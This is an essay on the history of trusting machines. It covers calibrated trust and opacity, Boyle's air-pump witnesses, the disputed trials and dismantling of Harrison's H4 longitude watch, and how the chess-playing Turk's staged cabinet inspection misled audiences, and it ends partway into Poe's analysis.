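# How people came to trust machines by watching them work and looking inside

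## What it means to trust a machine

Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and historians all study trust in machines. They ask why people let a machine do something that matters to them when they cannot fully check its work, and when people are right to do so. Researchers began studying the subject seriously in the 1980s, after computers had started to advise people on their decisions. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that early studies found users tended to follow the advice even when it was clearly wrong.

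Owners of ships, mines and mills had to decide whether to depend on new machines long before anybody studied how people make such decisions. They had roughly three things to go on. They could watch the machine work, they could examine how it worked or find an expert to examine it, or they could take the word of an institution that vouched for it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is the attitude that a machine will do what a person needs when the person cannot fully check it. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See on which much later work builds, defines trust a little more widely, to cover people as well as machines, as the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Both conditions matter, because nobody needs to trust a machine if they can verify its every step or would lose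 nothing if it failed.

Reliance is acting on a machine's output or leaving a task to it. Trust is an attitude, and a person can have it without relying on the machine, or rely on the machine without it. A man who is afraid of lifts may still take one to an appointment on the twelfth floor, while his colleague, who has complete confidence in the lift, takes the stairs for exercise. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how dependable the machine is. The man trusts the lift too little if its owners maintain it well, and his colleague trusts it too much if nobody has tested the safety brake for years.

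Lee and See explain the gap between attitude and behaviour with a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a thing shape a person's attitude to it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on is more trouble than doing the job by hand. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the literature has no agreed definition of "appropriate trust" and often confuses it with appropriate reliance. Yet trust and reliance can differ. In a 1994 study that they cite, information about an expert system improved people's sense of how reliable it was but hardly changed their willingness to take its advice.

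Calibration is easiest to picture as a graph, with the machine's real capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust equals capability. The area above the diagonal is overtrust, which leads people to use a machine where they should not. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not suspect that the automated navigation system had malfunctioned and let the ship drift off course until it ran aground. The area below the diagonal is distrust, which leads people to leave a capable machine unused.

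Resolution and specificity refine the graph. Resolution is how finely a person's trust follows differences in capability. Someone who trusts a new lift and a neglected one about equally has poor resolution, even if his average level of trust is about right. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A passenger may sensibly trust the doors but doubt the alarm button, or trust the lift on most days but avoid it while the power is flickering.

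Placing somebody on the graph requires knowing what the machine can really do, and a person who knew that beforehand would have little need for trust. People mostly judge calibration afterwards, when the machine has failed or has kept working, so it is easier to judge in historical cases than in present ones.

### Three grounds

A nervous man in a lift may have several reasons to trust it. He has taken it forty times and it has never stuck. This is a track record, which is evidence from watching a machine operate, in trials or in use. An engineer who has opened the machine room and measured the wear on the cables has evidence from inspection of the mechanism, which means examining a machine's parts, design or code to learn why it behaves as it does. The passenger can also rely on the certificate on the wall, signed by an inspector he will never meet. This is vouching, which is assurance from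 an inspector, insurer, regulator or auditor on whom others rely.

Lee and See also list three things: performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and has done, which corresponds to the track record. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the task, which inspection reveals. Purpose is why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it as intended. Between two people, the equivalent of purpose is goodwill. A machine has no goodwill, so the question becomes what its makers meant it to do and whether they have told the user.

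Lee and See sort information by whether it concerns a machine's performance, process or purpose. Vouching is a source of information, so it can support trust in any of the three, not only purpose. An inspector can vouch for performance (she ran the machine for a week), for process (she went through the drawings), or for purpose (she satisfied herself that the makers were hiding nothing). Lee and See's model places vouching in the organisational setting, together with reputation and gossip, through which people form a view of things they have never dealt with. For example, people trust engineers because of the education and regulation behind the role, and don't need to know anything about a particular engineer's ability.

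These grounds for trust also support one another. Someone who watches a machine for long enough will begin to guess how it works, and someone who knows how it works can predict its behaviour in conditions that nobody has yet tried, which is the main advantage of inspection over a track record. Forty uneventful rides are poor evidence of what a lift will do with a full car and a broken cable, since none of them included either, but an engineer who understands the brake can say. On the other hand, an engineer can overlook a fault that forty rides would have exposed. Vouching has the weaknesses of whatever method the voucher used, and the voucher may also have been careless, paid by the maker, or unqualified to judge. Lee and See cite earlier research which found that trust tends to be stable when it has several bases and fragile when it has only one, which is a reason to want more than one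 even when one looks sufficient.

### Opacity

Inspection can fail because there is nothing a person could usefully inspect. A machine is opaque to someone who cannot learn how it reaches its result. Jenna Burrell's paper *How the machine "thinks"* (2016) describes three sources of opacity in machine-learning algorithms. A firm or a government may keep the workings secret. The workings may be public, but a person may lack the expertise to read them, as most people cannot read program code. Or the algorithm may be so large and complex that even an expert with full access cannot follow it. These sources need different remedies. Disclosure removes secrecy, and training or a hired expert makes up for a lack of expertise, but neither helps much when the algorithm is too large and complex for experts to follow.

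*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that bear on whether its result is justified. Nearly every machine is opaque to nearly everyone in this sense, as a lift is to its passengers, because not knowing one relevant element is enough. A person may be able to overcome this opacity through study. Essential opacity is more serious because study cannot remove it: a process is *essentially* opaque to a person if, given the kind of being he or she is, knowing all of those elements is impossible.

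Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, whose calculations are too fast and numerous for any person or group to reproduce or follow in practice. In some simulations, the programmer writes rules only for many small agents, and large patterns appear that nobody programmed or could have found without running the program. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes Burrell's third source as a variant of this idea. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that such accounts always trace opacity to some limitation in the observer, and argues that some of the opacity in simulation and machine learning has no such origin. If he is right, a more capable observer would not necessarily find these systems less opaque.

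Humphreys notes that philosophers have long disagreed about whether the user of a scientific instrument must know what goes on between input and output before believing what it shows. Some hold that a process that has been right often enough deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

### Could people once see how machines worked?

According to a familiar story, people trusted old machines because they could see how they worked. Anyone who looked could follow the motion of the wheels and piston from one end of the machine to the other. In this story, trust weakened when electronics and software hid the workings from view.

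Humphreys makes a careful, much narrower claim. Before the 1940s, he writes, theoretical science could not automate the route from theory to application in a way that put parts of that route completely beyond human reach. He places this change in the mid-1940s, when scientists first ran Monte Carlo methods (calculation by repeated random sampling) on electronic computers. His claim is about what *some* human being could in principle have followed, and it leaves open whether the people who depended on a machine ever did.

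For the most part, people did not come to trust machines by watching them work and looking inside. A passenger behind a steam locomotive knew no more about the state of the boiler than an airline passenger knows about the flight software. The clock now looks like the model of an intelligible machine, but natural philosophers in the seventeenth century compared nature to a clock because a person could be sure of the hour on the dial without knowing which of several possible mechanisms was behind it.

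Opacity itself is not new either. A post at Crooked Timber (2026) recalls that for centuries people used "sympathy" to name processes, in the cosmos and in the mind, whose beginning and end they could see but whose middle they could not. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* finds the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that the number of people whose work goes into a common labourer's few comforts "exceeds all computation".

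The same essay gives a more telling example, that of Charles Babbage, the English designer of calculating engines. Babbage modeled his work on a French project that had produced enormous mathematical tables by dividing the arithmetic among many human computers. Each computer needed to understand only one step, while the mathematician at the top could understand the whole and in principle check any part of it. Babbage's engine would replace the human computers with machinery and keep the mathematician in the same role.

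The user did not look inside the machine, but someone else could, and the user relied on that person having done so. The old trust in visible mechanisms was therefore largely trust in the word of someone who had inspected them. It was only as reliable as the inspection itself and how accurately its results were passed on to everyone else.

### Witnesses at the air-pump

Looking also takes organisation. The classic study is *Seeing and Believing*, a chapter of Shapin and Schaffer's (1985) book on Robert Boyle's air-pump. Boyle, a wealthy experimenter, had the pump built in 1658 and 1659, mostly by Robert Hooke. It was a glass globe of about thirty quarts on top of a brass cylinder with a tight piston. The operator drew the piston down, opened a stopcock to let air from the globe into the cylinder, closed it, and forced the piston up to expel the air through a valve. Each stroke was harder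 than the last. The pump leaked, and the globes tended to crack.

Boyle wanted people who had not been there to accept his results as fact, and he held that one witness was not enough. He cited the criminal law, under which two witnesses could ordinarily convict a murderer but one could not. So the Royal Society, the new scientific body in London, brought the pump to its assembly rooms and operated it in front of an audience, and Hooke drew up a rule that some of those present should sign the register. For the most important trials, Boyle named his witnesses and gave their qualifications. Three mathematicians, Wallis, Ward and Wren, attested to the experiment he valued most. An Oxford professor's word counted for more than an Oxfordshire peasant's. Wintroub (2019), in *The pharmakon of 'If'*, describes this experimental culture as shaped largely by exclusions based on faith, gender and class.

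Anyone who doubted the witnesses could in theory build a pump, but few did. Shapin (1984), in *Pump and Circumstance*, could trace at most seven pumps in the decade after the invention, and by the 1670s Boyle had despaired of others repeating his experiments. Most people could only read about them. Boyle described his experiments in great detail, including the failures, and commissioned engravings that showed the actual machine, even its shadows, so that readers could feel they had been in the room. Shapin and Schaffer call this virtual witnessing, and they think it did more to establish Boyle's facts than either the live audience or the replications.

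One of Boyle's trials shows how little people could settle just by watching. Two polished marble discs will cling together in ordinary air. Boyle thought that air pressure held them, so he expected them to separate once he had pumped the air out of the globe around them. He hung a four-ounce weight on the lower disc and pumped, but the discs stayed together. Boyle kept his theory and blamed a leak. He had some independent reason to, since the mercury in a barometer inside the globe never fell all the way, and he was right that air has pressure. But spectators saw only that the discs stayed together, and had to infer whether the theory or the seals were at fault. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought the whole programme misconceived, inferred instead that the globe was always full. He also denied that the Society's rooms were a public place.

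The air-pump was a research instrument, and no human life depended on it. More depends on a boiler or a voting machine, and some of the parties involved have money to lose. Boyle's way of gathering belief still applies to such machines, and so do the historian's questions. In *The House of Experiment in Seventeenth-Century England*, Shapin asks who attended experiments, how they stood in the room and on what terms they got in. For a machine that people came to trust, four questions are enough. Who looked? It was seldom the user. Could they see the dial, a demonstration that the owner had arranged, or the parts themselves? What did they infer, given that what they saw might allow at least two conclusions, as the marbles did? And what happened when the machine went into use and people who had never looked began to depend on it?

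## Harrison's longitude watch and the demand to see inside it

In the 1760s the British government had to decide whether to trust a watch, which historians call H4. Its maker, John Harrison, was a carpenter who had taught himself clockmaking. He said it would let a ship's officers work out how far east or west they were. A reward of £20,000 and the safety of ships depended on whether he was right. Harrison and the officials who judged him quarrelled for about ten years. *The Birth of the Board of Longitude* (Baker, Dunn and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute about adequate testing, disclosure and whether anyone else could reproduce the watch, along with accusations of self-interest.

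The officials had reasons for caution, although popular histories usually take Harrison's side. *Book spotlight* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Physics, explains that eighteenth-century Britain was full of "projectors" with schemes to sell. Many of these schemes failed or were frauds, and the search for longitude had a reputation not much better than that of perpetual motion.

### How a clock gives longitude

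The Earth turns 360 degrees in 24 hours, or one degree every four minutes, so noon comes four minutes later for every degree a ship sails west. A navigator can find the local time from the height of the Sun. If he has a clock set to the time at the port he left, the difference between the two times gives his longitude. If the clock shows two in the afternoon at local noon, the ship is 30 degrees west of the port.

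In *Remarks on a Pamphlet Lately published by the Rev. Mr. Maskelyne* (1767), Harrison points out that a watch does not have to keep perfect time, as long as it gains or loses the same amount every day. This daily gain or loss is the watch's rate. If a watch gains ten seconds a day, the navigator knows that it is five minutes fast after thirty days, and he subtracts five minutes. His correction is wrong only if the rate changes without his knowing.

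In 1714 Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find longitude at sea. The full sum required an accuracy of half a degree on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies, with less money for two-thirds of a degree or a whole one. Half a degree is 30 geographical miles at the equator, or two minutes of time, which allows a watch an unexplained error of just under three seconds a day over a six-week voyage. According to Shipping Wonders of the World, Harrison knew that the best pocket watches of his time were not reliable to within five minutes a day.

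### Two voyages to the West Indies

Harrison had been working on sea clocks for over thirty years when he asked for the official trial. His son William took the watch to Jamaica in HMS *Deptford* in late 1761. On the way, William predicted that they would sight Madeira sooner than the crew expected. *Longitude and Chronometers of the 18th Century* (Gould, 1995) relates that the captain offered odds of five to one against the watch but held his course anyway, and saw the island the next morning. According to Royal Museums Greenwich, the captain was so impressed that he asked to buy the Harrisons' next timekeeper.

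By the usual account, the watch was wrong by five seconds when the ship reached Jamaica in January 1762. That is one and a quarter minutes of longitude, or little more than a mile. Someone had to calculate this error by allowing for the watch's rate and working out the true time from observations of the Sun at Portsmouth and in Jamaica. Anyone who disputed one of these steps could therefore dispute the result.

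The Commissioners of Longitude, whom Parliament had appointed as judges, chose three men to do the computation. Harrison complains that the Commissioners refused to let him name someone to check it, told him the watch had failed, and would not show him the figures. He saw the figures three years later, when the House of Commons asked for them. He claims that two of the three computations proved nothing and the third was in his favour. The observer at Portsmouth had found noon by timing the Sun at equal heights in the morning and afternoon. Two of the Commissioners had also objected to these observations because he had moved his instrument in between. Harrison thought that anyone who made this objection did not understand the instrument.

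The Commissioners' resolution, which the Cambridge Digital Library reproduces, is milder than Harrison's version. They found that the experiments "have not been sufficient to determine the Longitude at sea", but called the watch "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public", granted Harrison £2,500 and ordered a second voyage. Neither side's papers are neutral. According to Cambridge Digital Library's *Confirmed minutes of the Board of Longitude, 1737-1779*, the minutes contain errors, and many from 1765 onwards are based on notes by Nevil Maskelyne, an astronomer whom Harrison came to regard as his chief enemy. Harrison's supporters also produced an account, probably written by the instrument maker James Short, according to Cambridge Digital Library's *Account of John Harrison and his chronometer*.

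For the second trial, the Commissioners tried to remove the doubt about the astronomy by sending Maskelyne ahead to Barbados to determine the island's longitude from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons. All observers see these eclipses at the same moment, so the difference between their local times gives the distance east or west between them. William followed with the watch and arrived in May 1764. After seven weeks it was out by 38.4 seconds, or 9.6 geographical miles, well inside the thirty allowed. HPDST's *Second Trial of John Harrison's H.4 to the West Indies* (1966), an extract from a biography of Harrison, puts Maskelyne's longitude for the island within 8.77 miles of the modern value. This was exceptional for the time, but the longitude used to judge the watch was off by nearly as much as the watch appeared to be.

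Harrison's side also claimed that the watch gained only 54 seconds over the 156-day round trip. HPDST notes that nobody took official precautions against interference on the way home, so this more impressive figure rests largely on the Harrisons' word.

### Luck, skill or a method

In February 1765 the Commissioners, by now a regular body known as the Board of Longitude, accepted that the watch had kept time within the strictest limits of the 1714 Act, but they did not want to pay the whole reward. According to the Royal Naval Association's *From wooden clocks to a global Royal Navy* (2021), the Board had suggested after the voyage to Jamaica that luck might have played a part. Now it also wanted to know whether the watch was a one-off.

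Both doubts were reasonable. A mediocre watch can arrive with the right time if it loses in the tropics what it gained in the Channel. Even if the watch was excellent, making it might depend on one old man's skill, and the navy could not get more of them after he died. More voyages would have made luck a less likely explanation, but they could not have shown that anyone else was able to build the watch.

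The Board therefore proposed to divide the reward, and Parliament agreed in an Act of May 1765. Harrison would receive the first £10,000, less the £2,500 he already had, once he had explained how the watch worked and handed over his timekeepers. He would receive the other £10,000 once further timekeepers had been made and tested successfully. According to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison*, these had to determine longitude to within half a degree, the same standard as in 1714.

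Harrison thought this was cheating. He believed the 1714 Act had set a definite test and that he had passed it. Before the voyage to Barbados, William had asked the Board to put in writing that success would earn the reward, and Lord Sandwich, who was presiding, had told him this would be "mere Tautology". The new conditions were also vague. By Harrison's account, the Board took seven months to decide how many more watches it wanted and another eleven to propose a way of testing them. It demanded "experimental exhibitions" without making clear to him what they were. He walked out of one meeting declaring that he would not comply "so long as he had a drop of English Blood in his Body", unless the Board explained itself.

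The Board had a legal defence, though no court ever ruled on it. The method had to be practicable and useful as well as accurate, and the 1714 Act had appointed people to judge. Baker and colleagues treat the longitude legislation in general as open-ended and revisable. The demand for disclosure dated from at least 1763, when Parliament passed *An Act for the encouragement of John Harrison*, whose full title continues "to publish and make known his invention". The test of 1765 was better than the test of 1714, because the public was buying a method and a voyage could only try out one watch. Harrison objected to the timing, and on that point he had a strong case.

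### The watch in pieces

On 14 August 1765 Harrison began to take the watch apart at his house in Red Lion Square, London. Stanley (2024), in *The Principles of Mr. Harrison's Time-keeper*, lists the audience: the watchmakers Larcum Kendall, Thomas Mudge and William Matthews, the instrument maker John Bird, the clergymen William Ludlam and John Michell, and Maskelyne, who had become Astronomer Royal and so a member of the Board. They were much better qualified than most audiences for Boyle's air-pump, and they had the watch's parts in front of them.

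Harrison finished explaining the watch on 22 August. The witnesses certified that he had done so "to our entire Satisfaction", had answered every question, and had given them drawings that matched the parts. They did not certify that another workman could build the watch from the drawings, which is what the second half of the reward was for.

Much of what they saw was there to keep the watch's rate constant. A watch measures time by the swings of a balance, a wheel that turns back and forth against a fine spring. Heat slows an ordinary watch, chiefly because the spring grows weaker. Harrison corrected for this with a strip of brass and steel riveted together. Brass expands more than steel, so the strip bends when the temperature changes. One end of the strip was fixed, and the other carried two pins with the balance spring running between them. As the strip bent, the pins shortened the working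 part of the spring in hot weather and lengthened it in cold. A shorter spring is stiffer and speeds the watch up again. Harrison adjusted the strip by comparing how the watch ran in cold air with how it ran beside a fire.

His other device evened out the driving force. A mainspring pulls harder just after it is wound, and the friction of the wheels varies as the oil thickens. Harrison put a small spring close to the balance and had the rest of the machinery rewind it eight times a minute. The part that measured time therefore ran for only seven and a half seconds on each winding, with nearly the same push every time. He wrote that the other wheels had no more to do with measuring time than the person who wound the watch each day.

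From these and other features Harrison concluded that "such a Time-keeper goes entirely from Principle, and not from Chance". This answered the suspicion of luck directly and well, because someone who understands the brass and steel strip has a reason to expect the watch to keep its rate on a hot voyage it has never made. The dismantling also revealed weaknesses that the voyages had hidden. Harrison says he told the witnesses that he had never tried the watch at freezing point and that its rate would change in some positions. Maskelyne's notes, which Stanley transcribes, confirm the second point. The Harrisons had not adjusted the watch equally for all positions, so on the way to Barbados somebody had reset the angle of its box whenever the ship leaned the other way, and the figure of 38.4 seconds depended partly on this.

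The notes also show how much depended on craft. The maker rubbed away a little of the balance spring if it was too strong, and thickened the strip's edge by burnishing if the strip corrected too much. Stanley repeats a biographer's remark that apparently nobody still knows how Harrison shaped the watch's tiny diamond parts. The design followed principles, as Harrison claimed, but making the watch still took an extraordinary workman. Mudge, at least, was not put off, and later told the House of Commons that he could make such watches as well as Harrison.

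### Ten months at Greenwich

Harrison kept the watch for two months after the dismantling, experimented on it and changed its rate. The Board then took it from him and locked it up at the Admiralty for six months. In May 1766 it went to the Royal Observatory in Greenwich, where Maskelyne compared it with the observatory's clock until March 1767.

In the six weeks from 6 July to 17 August, the watch gained 11 minutes 50 seconds. Four minutes of time correspond to one degree of longitude, so this was an error of almost 3 degrees, six times what the Act allowed. But the gain averaged 16.9 seconds a day, and a navigator who knew this rate could subtract it and remove almost all of the error. Harrison made this calculation and concluded that Maskelyne's own observations proved the watch a success.

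Maskelyne, in *An account of the going of Mr John Harrison's watch*, had come to the opposite conclusion. For the first six weeks he compared the watch with true time and made no correction for its rate. This was unfair, and he should have known better, since he had recorded in his notes from the dismantling that the watch had no adjustment for keeping true time. He then compared each later period with the one before it. Harrison ridiculed this too, but here Maskelyne was closer to what happens at sea, where a navigator has only the rate measured before he sailed and has to hope that it stays the same.

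Harrison took his rate from the same six weeks that he was correcting, so the total was bound to come out right. He offered a second figure, 16.8 seconds, but this was an average over most of the ten months, and no sailor could have had it in July. A fair calculation needs a rate from before the period. Maskelyne wrote that the watch had gained nearly 20 seconds a day from the start, while Harrison had been telling friends 18 or 19. The answer depends heavily on which figure one takes:

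| Rate subtracted (seconds a day) | Correction over 42 days | Error left | Error in longitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 s | 710 s | 2.96° |
| 20 | 840 s | 130 s | 0.54° |
| 19 | 798 s | 88 s | 0.37° |
| 18 | 756 s | 46 s | 0.19° |
| 16.9 | 710 s | under 1 s | under 0.01° |

The watch just misses the half-degree limit with Maskelyne's round figure and passes with either of Harrison's. A change of about three seconds a day in its rate was enough to lose the full reward. At the dismantling, Harrison had remarked that the watch was running two or three seconds a day slower than before because it needed cleaning, so by his own account a little dirt could cause nearly all of the error allowed.

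Other parts of the test were harder on the watch than a voyage would have been. Maskelyne tried it in upright positions that it would never take at sea, as he acknowledged. He also kept it running through a January frost, and Harrison objected that the temperature between a ship's decks never fell to freezing. In summer the watch sat in a glass-lidded box on a window seat facing south-east, while the thermometer meant to show its temperature hung in the shade. Harrison excluded the periods of frost and upright testing and declared that the watch had kept within the limits in all the remaining six-week periods, but he did not print the calculations.

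Harrison was just as critical of how Maskelyne conducted the test. The watch's box had two locks, and an officer from Greenwich Hospital, a home for old and disabled sailors, held one of the keys so that Maskelyne could never open it alone. According to Harrison, some of these officers could hardly climb the hill to the observatory, and once there they unlocked the box and sat down until Maskelyne had finished. The locks could be picked "with a crooked Nail", and one of them was out of order in July. Maskelyne printed none of the officers' attestations, although Boyle had printed the names of his witnesses. Even if the officers had guarded the watch perfectly, Maskelyne would still have been in charge of the clock he compared it with, and altering that clock would have made the watch seem wrong.

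Harrison's largest complaint was about Maskelyne. Maskelyne favoured the lunar-distance method, in which a navigator measures the angle between the Moon and the Sun or a star and works out the time from tables. Harrison accused him of having a financial interest in it. He also pointed out serious problems with the method. The Moon is too close to the Sun for about six days a month, and an error of one minute of arc in the angle puts the longitude out by half a degree.

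None of this proves that Maskelyne, the Astronomer Royal, altered a reading, and Harrison, with £10,000 at stake, was no more disinterested than he was. But the Board had let a rival of Harrison's run the test with no effective check on him, and it should have seen that Harrison would never accept the result. Maskelyne concluded, as Harrison quotes him, that nobody could depend on the watch to keep the longitude within a degree for six weeks, or within half a degree for more than a fortnight. He added that it was "a useful and valuable invention" and might help navigation considerably when combined with observations of the Moon.

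### Kendall's copy

The Board had meanwhile paid for a different kind of test. In 1766 it contracted with Kendall, who had been at the dismantling, to copy the watch for £450. Harrison said scornfully that the Board had paid Kendall in full in advance to "make Parts like Parts", with no obligation that the copy should run at all. He was wrong about the payment, at least. XNATMAP's *Prior to Cook’s second voyage*, which draws on the historian Derek Howse's work, quotes the Board's order to pay Kendall the second half only after the copy had passed an examination.

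Kendall showed the copy, K1, to the Board, then spent more than nine months adjusting it before delivering it in January 1770. He then took both watches to pieces so that the five other men the Board had sent to the dismantling could compare the parts. They found that the two agreed "in all essential circumstances". William Harrison watched and conceded that Kendall's workmanship was in some respects better than his father's.

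Harrison had a point about copying parts, since a workman can do it without knowing what each part is for. Getting the copy to keep time is harder, because the workman must know what each adjustment does. Kendall's copy, K1, also provided an unplanned test when it stopped at Greenwich in January 1772. Maskelyne could not restart it, even by warming it at the fire. Kendall opened it in front of two other watchmakers, who saw that a spoke of one wheel had caught on an arm of the rewinding mechanism. He freed the spoke and the watch ran. This showed that people other than Harrison could now diagnose and repair such a watch.

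That July, K1 sailed with James Cook on his second voyage to the South Seas. The Board gave the captain, the first lieutenant and the astronomer each a key to the watch's box and required all three to attend the daily winding. Wherever the ship stayed long enough, the astronomer set up an observatory on shore and measured the watch's rate again.

K1 did very well. Over more than five months of extreme cold and tropical heat, it strayed from its measured rate by 8 minutes 34.5 seconds, or about 2.1 degrees. At that pace it would have been roughly 0.6 of a degree out after six weeks, which a strict reader of the 1714 Act could still have faulted. It was losing three-eighths of a second a day when it left Greenwich and gaining 13 seconds a day when it came back three years later. Cook called it "our faithful guide through all the vicissitudes of climates", and mentioned in the same sentence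 that he occasionally corrected it by the Moon. Maskelyne had recommended this combination in 1767. The voyage confirmed both Harrison's claim that the watch was good enough to navigate by and Maskelyne's view that its rate would wander.

On the way home, Cook trusted K1 enough to steer straight for Saint Helena, which came into sight at daybreak on 15 May 1775. Captains looking for a small island usually sailed to its latitude well to one side of it, then followed that latitude until they saw land. An East India Company ship was sailing with Cook, and the Company's ships soon began to carry chronometers. Most other ships waited because the watches cost too much. Harrison had guessed that the price would fall to about £100 within a few years, but bringing it down took simpler designs by later makers, and Royal Museums Greenwich dates the wider use of chronometers to the start of the 1800s.

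Harrison got his money from Parliament before Cook returned with Kendall's copy. He and William had built another watch, H5, which George III tested at his own observatory at Kew. Gould gives its total error as four and a half seconds in ten weeks. The Board refused to count an unofficial trial, so Harrison petitioned the House of Commons in 1772. The next year Parliament passed a special Act granting Harrison, then about eighty, £8,750. This brought his reward to £18,750 but did not settle who had been right about the Act of 1714.

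## The chess-playing Turk and staged inspection

Around 1770, a Hungarian official named Wolfgang von Kempelen began showing a machine that seemed to play chess. A figure in Turkish dress sat behind a wooden chest with a chessboard on top, moved the pieces with its left hand and usually won. Before each game, the exhibitor opened the chest to convince spectators that nobody was inside, but a strong chess player was hidden there.

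Kempelen toured Europe with the Turk in the 1780s. After his death in 1804 it passed to Johann Maelzel, a showman and maker of musical machines, who took it to London in 1818 and to the United States in 1826. *Observations on the Automaton Chess Player* (1819), by an anonymous Oxford graduate, gives the chest's size as three and a half feet long, two feet deep and two and a half feet high, which sounds cramped for a grown man even without clockwork. Yet Maelzel's best player, William Schlumberger, was over six feet tall, according to *The Last of a Veteran Chess Player* (1857), a detailed account of the interior by Mitchell, the son of one of the Turk's last owners.

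### Opening the cabinet

The chest held a small cupboard, a large cupboard and, beneath them, a long drawer. The drawer's back ran on wheels, so that the drawer looked as deep as the chest when Maelzel pulled it out, but a trough more than a foot wide was hidden behind it. The player sat in this trough on a low seat with greased runners, his legs stretched out behind the drawer. He could slide along iron rails from the back of the small cupboard into the large one, closing a thin door after him.

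Robert Willis's *An Attempt to Analyse the Automaton Chess Player* (1821) recorded Maelzel's routine in London. Maelzel first unlocked the front of the small cupboard, which was so crowded with wheels and levers that nobody could see far into it. He then opened a second door at the back and held up a lighted candle, and the audience saw the light glimmer through the works. The hidden player didn't block the light, being in the large cupboard, which was still shut. Maelzel then took away the candle and locked the back door. He left the front door open, so spectators felt they were still watching the inside of the cupboard, but it was dark again and the player could move in behind the machinery.

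Maelzel next opened the drawer and took out the chessmen and a cushion. Willis thought this was mainly to give the player time. Maelzel then opened the large cupboard, front and back, and held the candle there too. It contained a few pieces of brass and plenty of empty space. He wheeled the chest round, lifted the Turk's robe and opened small doors in its body and thigh. Finally he shut everything, spent a while at the back pretending to adjust the works, and wound the machine with a key.

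Mitchell describes a different order, in which Maelzel first opened the fronts of both cupboards while the player hid behind the small cupboard's machinery. Maelzel showed that cupboard from the back only after the player had slid across. The routine may have changed over the years, but in both versions the player moved to stay out of the audience's sight.

Once the doors were shut, the hidden player swung the partitions aside and worked by candlelight. The opponent's pieces on the Turk's board contained magnets, and a small iron disc hung under each of the 64 squares. When somebody lifted a piece, the disc beneath it dropped and swung, and another disc rose where the piece was put down. The player copied the move onto his own pegboard and chose a reply. He then guided the Turk's arm to the matching square above with a pantograph, a jointed frame that reproduces a movement at a distance.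 He also set some wheels turning to make a noise. According to a newspaper article, *Automation Chess Player*, the exhibitor left his inspection candle burning nearby so that nobody would notice light escaping from the chest.

### Why the display persuaded

Each view that Maelzel offered was real. Nobody was in the small cupboard when the candle shone through it. Spectators mistakenly combined views from different moments and believed they had seen the whole interior at once. Willis estimated that nearly half the chest was out of sight when the display ended.

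People who had only read about the Turk could be misled in the same way. In his published letters about Kempelen's exhibitions, Karl von Windisch assured readers that Kempelen did not shut one door as he opened another. But Willis noticed that the engraving published with the letters showed two of the back doors closed. Windisch's readers, like Boyle's, had a picture to look at, but most of them probably believed the text.

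Spectators also mistook the clockwork for the cause of the play, because they had seen wheels and heard a key turn and machinery grind before the arm moved. Willis asked what evidence there was that the machinery moved or affected the arm. There was none, because Maelzel showed the works only at rest and closed the doors before the game. Willis argued that an inventor with a real mechanism would have wanted to show as much of it running as he could without giving away his secret. Mitchell later confirmed that the brass pieces were thin and were there only to deceive.

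Real automata of the time could perform complex tasks. In 1774 the Swiss watchmaker Pierre Jaquet-Droz built a mechanical boy that dips a goose quill in ink and writes. Jaquet-Droz's *The Writer* explains that a wheel with teeth of different lengths selects each letter, and that the text can have up to 40 characters over four lines. The Long Now Foundation's *A 240 Year Old Programmable Computer Boy* describes three followers that press against the edges of shaped discs called cams, whose shapes guide the arm and set the pressure of the pen. Linda Hall Library's *Pierre Jaquet Droz* reports that the boy still works and that its museum in Neuchâtel runs it for visitors once a month.

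Someone who doubts that the wheel controls the writing can rearrange its letters and see whether the sentence changes. The Turk's audience could not run a test like this. Maelzel decided which doors to open, in what order and for how long, and nobody could stop a wheel to see whether the arm stopped too. Such an inspection is weak evidence, however many people attend, because the owner can show them the same thing whether or not the visible parts operate the machine.

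Some spectators took it for granted that the Turk had a hidden director. One of them recommended Kempelen to Benjamin Franklin in 1782, in a letter that Mitchell's article reprints, and said he had watched the Turk twice "without discovering his intelligent director anywhere in or about him". Kempelen himself called the machine a trifle that owed its success to illusion. But *Automaton*, a short encyclopaedia article, concedes that the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once given the mechanical chess player full credit.

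### Willis and the winding key

Willis could study the machine only as a spectator, and his best evidence came from the key. Any machine driven by a spring or a weight has to be wound in proportion to the work it does, and the key will turn only so far. Willis noted that the Turk once made 63 moves on a single winding, but at other times Maelzel wound it again after seven moves, or three, and once after none. The key seemed to make the same number of turns every time, so it could not be winding a spring that drove the arm. Willis concluded that it was connected to little more than a ratchet that made the right sound.

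This did not prove that a man was inside. Willis first considered whether Maelzel controlled the figure with a wire or a magnet, but rejected the idea because Maelzel often stood well away from the chest while the arm was moving. He then worked out from the dimensions that a person of ordinary size could fit inside. He inferred that there was a hidden space behind the drawer, which he estimated at 1 foot 2 inches by 8 inches by 3 feet 11 inches. The space existed and his width was about right, but his length is puzzling because it is five inches more than the Oxford graduate gave for the whole chest.

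Willis was wrong about what happened after the doors closed. He proposed that the player climbed into the hollow figure, watched the board through its waistcoat and put his left arm into the Turk's sleeve. The player actually stayed in the chest and followed the game from underneath. But Willis had shown one way to produce the effect, and he fairly claimed only that this made a hidden player probable.

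### Poe's seventeen observations

Edgar Allan Poe saw the Turk in Richmond, Virginia, and published *Maelzel's Chess-Player* in April 1836. The essay, reprinted in *April 1836 (Texts)* (Pollin, 1997), lists seventeen observations as evidence that a man was hidden inside the machine. Although Poe presents himself as reasoning alone, *April 1836 (Notes)* (Pollin, 1997) describes the argument as almost entirely second-hand and traces much of it to an 1832 book by the physicist David Brewster, who had drawn on Willis.

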